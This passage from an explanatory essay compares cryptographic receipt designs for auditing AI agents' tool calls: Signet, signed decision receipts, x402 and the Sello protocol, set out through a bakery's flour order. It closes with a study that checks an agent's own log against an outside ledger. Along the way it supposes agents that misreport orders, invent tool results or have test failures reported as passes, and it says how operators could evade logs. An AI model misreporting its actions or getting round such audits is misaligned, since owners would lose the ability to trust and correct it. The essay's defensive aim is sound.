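K-Veritas is less convincing against the operator, who runs the machine the recorder is on. The operator could run a second copy of the agent without the recorder. The operator could also drop an entry and recompute the later links before the server signs the last one, since the server can't check what the hashes stand for. In discussing scientific experiments, Keita and Homan concede that an observer of this kind can't withstand a tampered operating system. Their definition is a good standard for judging designs, but K-Veritas doesn't seem to meet it against a determined operator.

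### Who signs the receipt

A receipt is a signed record of a single action. It can be taken out of the log and sent to whoever needs it. Designs differ mainly in who signs. With Signet, the agent signs each tool call with its own key. The server can also sign, but Signet offers this for cases "when you control both sides".

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, sign receipts with a key that the model can't access. If the model outputs a claim that it found three emails in a search that never ran, there is no receipt to support the claim.

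*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies receipts for an agent's tool calls. Typically, a gateway between the agent and its tools issues a receipt recording whether it allowed a call. A receipt may also cite outside evidence, for example that a customer consented. Farley warns that citing this evidence adds nothing unless the outside party signed it with a key the gateway does not control.

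The service that receives the call can sign instead. x402 is a protocol for charging for individual web requests. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a seller's server can sign a receipt for each paid response, giving the web address, the payer's wallet, the payment network and the time. The server hands this receipt to the client, so an agent that wants to hide the call could discard it.

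| Signer | Example | Could a deceptive model forge a receipt? | Could a dishonest operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Signet | Yes, if the model can reach the key | Yes |
| The agent's runtime | *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* | No | Yes |
| The operator's gateway | Farley | No | Yes |
| The service | x402 | No | Only with the service's help or its key |

### How Sello works

Sello, a protocol from May 2026 named after the Spanish word for a seal or stamp, also has the service sign, but it doesn't rely on the agent to deliver the receipt. An order from the bakery would go like this:

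1. The agent gets an authorisation token, signed by its issuer. The token contains a public encryption key whose secret half only the bakery's owner holds.
2. The agent sends its order to the mill with the token.
3. The mill checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
4. The mill's software writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, and hashes of the order and the reply. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, attaches a hash of the token, and signs the whole package with the mill's key.
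5. The mill sends the package to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. Later, the owner hashes the same token and searches the log for that hash.
7. For each result, the owner checks the log's proof and the mill's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The mill has to sign the receipts because the operator could otherwise write them itself. The receipts have to be encrypted because the log is public and other bakeries could read the orders. The encryption key has to be inside the signed token because a hijacked agent could otherwise supply a different key and leave the owner with receipts that nobody at the bakery can open.

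The public log holds the receipt so that the agent can't lose it and the mill can't quietly delete it. Outside witnesses sign the log's top hash, so whoever runs the log can't secretly rewrite old entries. Searching by token lets the owner find receipts without asking the operator which services the agent used.

Sello assumes an attacker who controls both the agent and its operator but doesn't have the services' signing keys. Most agent logs can't handle an attacker this strong. But the owner also needs a token issuer independent of the operator. If the operator issued the tokens, it could give the agent a second one that the owner never saw. Services would issue valid receipts for it, and the owner wouldn't know what to search for.

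If a thief steals the mill's key, the mill can revoke it, and owners then reject receipts that entered the log after the revocation. Sello uses the log's time because the thief could put any date on the receipt.

The cryptography takes little time or space. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each signed package was 467 bytes. The timings exclude the time needed to reach a real log over the internet. To avoid making the agent wait, a service can reply first and submit the receipt afterwards, but a crash in between could lose the receipt, much as Shaw's database lost decisions.

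Sello is a proposal by one independent researcher, who put its adoption in 2026 at zero. Working code exists, including a Python package released in June 2026. But the project is still an early draft, according to its documentation, and future work includes checking proofs from Rekor (Sigstore's public log) and managing services' identities in real use.

### What a genuine receipt settles

Suppose the agent orders 2,000 kilograms and tells the owner that it ordered 200. The owner finds the mill's receipt, which contains only a hash of the order, and asks the operator for the order itself. If the operator produces a version that says 200, its hash won't match the one in the receipt. The owner then knows that this version is false, but still has to get the real order from the mill to learn the true quantity.

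This works only if the mill is honest. A mill with too much flour could agree with the operator to report an order for 2,000 kilograms that the agent never placed, and its signature on the false receipt would still be valid. Sello suggests comparing receipts from several services as a defence. If the bakery's bank also issued receipts, a large order without a matching payment would look suspicious. But a single email to the mill may involve no other service that issues receipts.

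A receipt also identifies a token, not an AI. An employee of the operator could copy the token and place an order by hand, and the receipt would look the same. Even a delegation token that names the agent wouldn't show who or what had used it.

Zhao gives an example of the same problem with an email account. A firm's signed agent log lists three emails with attachments, but its mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao therefore treats the sender as undecidable until another record settles the question. An agent that orders with the owner's personal login creates the opposite problem, because the mill receives no agent token to attach a Sello receipt to.

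### Valid receipts and complete sets

Even if every receipt the owner finds is genuine, others may be missing. A transparency log can prove that it contains a particular entry, but that proof doesn't show that the owner's search returned every matching entry. If the log contains twenty receipts for the agent's token and returns only ten, those ten still pass every check.

A search might miss a receipt because the log's operator is withholding entries, because the search index doesn't cover the field that holds the token's hash, or because the owner is searching one log while the mill uses another. An owner can get around this by downloading the whole log and checking it against the top hash that the witnesses signed. Services could also send each receipt to several logs, or a log could sign a statement that its results were complete, though Sello doesn't yet include such a statement.

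None of these remedies recovers a receipt that nobody issued. If the agent buys from a mill that doesn't use Sello, the owner finds an empty log, just as if the agent had done nothing. The proposal suggests that selected services could issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, so that missing receipts would be noticeable. But the operator could block that traffic, and regular receipts from one mill wouldn't reveal an order placed with another.

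Receipts are better at proving that an agent broke a rule than that it kept one. Suppose the agent's owner has forbidden flour orders above 300 kilograms. If the owner has an order for 2,000 kilograms that matches the hash in a genuine receipt, that one receipt is enough to show a violation. To show that the agent never broke the rule, the owner would need records from every place where it could have bought flour.

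### Why a mill would sign

Services currently have little reason to issue receipts. Sello's designer suggests this might change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only purchases that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

The law seems unlikely to help soon. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes that this requirement starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also doesn't specify which records would settle a given question or who should write them. The requirement applies to the AI system, not the businesses it deals with. An agent that buys flour would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

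x402 appeals to sellers more directly. Customers can attach its receipts to reviews to show that they really bought something, and new clients may trust a seller who gives proof of delivery. These are plausible benefits for an unknown online seller, but smaller for a mill whose customers already know it.

The mill's signature is also weak evidence in the mill's favour, because the mill can sign whatever it likes. It is much better evidence against the mill, for example if the mill signs for an order and never delivers. In a dispute over payment, the mill would rather have something the bakery's owner signed, such as a payment mandate. Since the owner gets most of the benefit of a Sello receipt, customers or payment companies will probably have to push services to issue them.

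### Comparing two accounts

Some of the benefit of signed receipts is available without persuading any services to sign them. Dai and colleagues kept a second ledger outside the harness, which recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the agent's own record with this ledger. Events that appeared only in the ledger had been left out of the agent's record, and entries with no match in the ledger had been invented or altered.

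They fixed the rules in advance, then tested this on runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It did detect missing calls in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped them.

In practice, the operator might also run the second ledger, and could then falsify both. But the agent also calls the model provider's service, and the provider may keep its own copies of those calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The bakery's owner would probably need the operator's cooperation to get such copies, since the account with the provider is usually the operator's. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has copies.

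The provider's copies show what the model read and wrote, which may differ from what happened. In another experiment, the researchers made the harness report a failed software test as passed, both in its record and to the model, so the provider's copies contained the same false result as the record. The ledger of programs had stored the test's real result, which exposed the false report.

In the bakery example, the provider's copy would show the order as it left the model, and the mill's receipt would show the order as it reached the mill. If the provider's copy shows 200 kilograms and the mill's receipt shows 2,000, something changed the order in between, and the owner should check the operator's software first.
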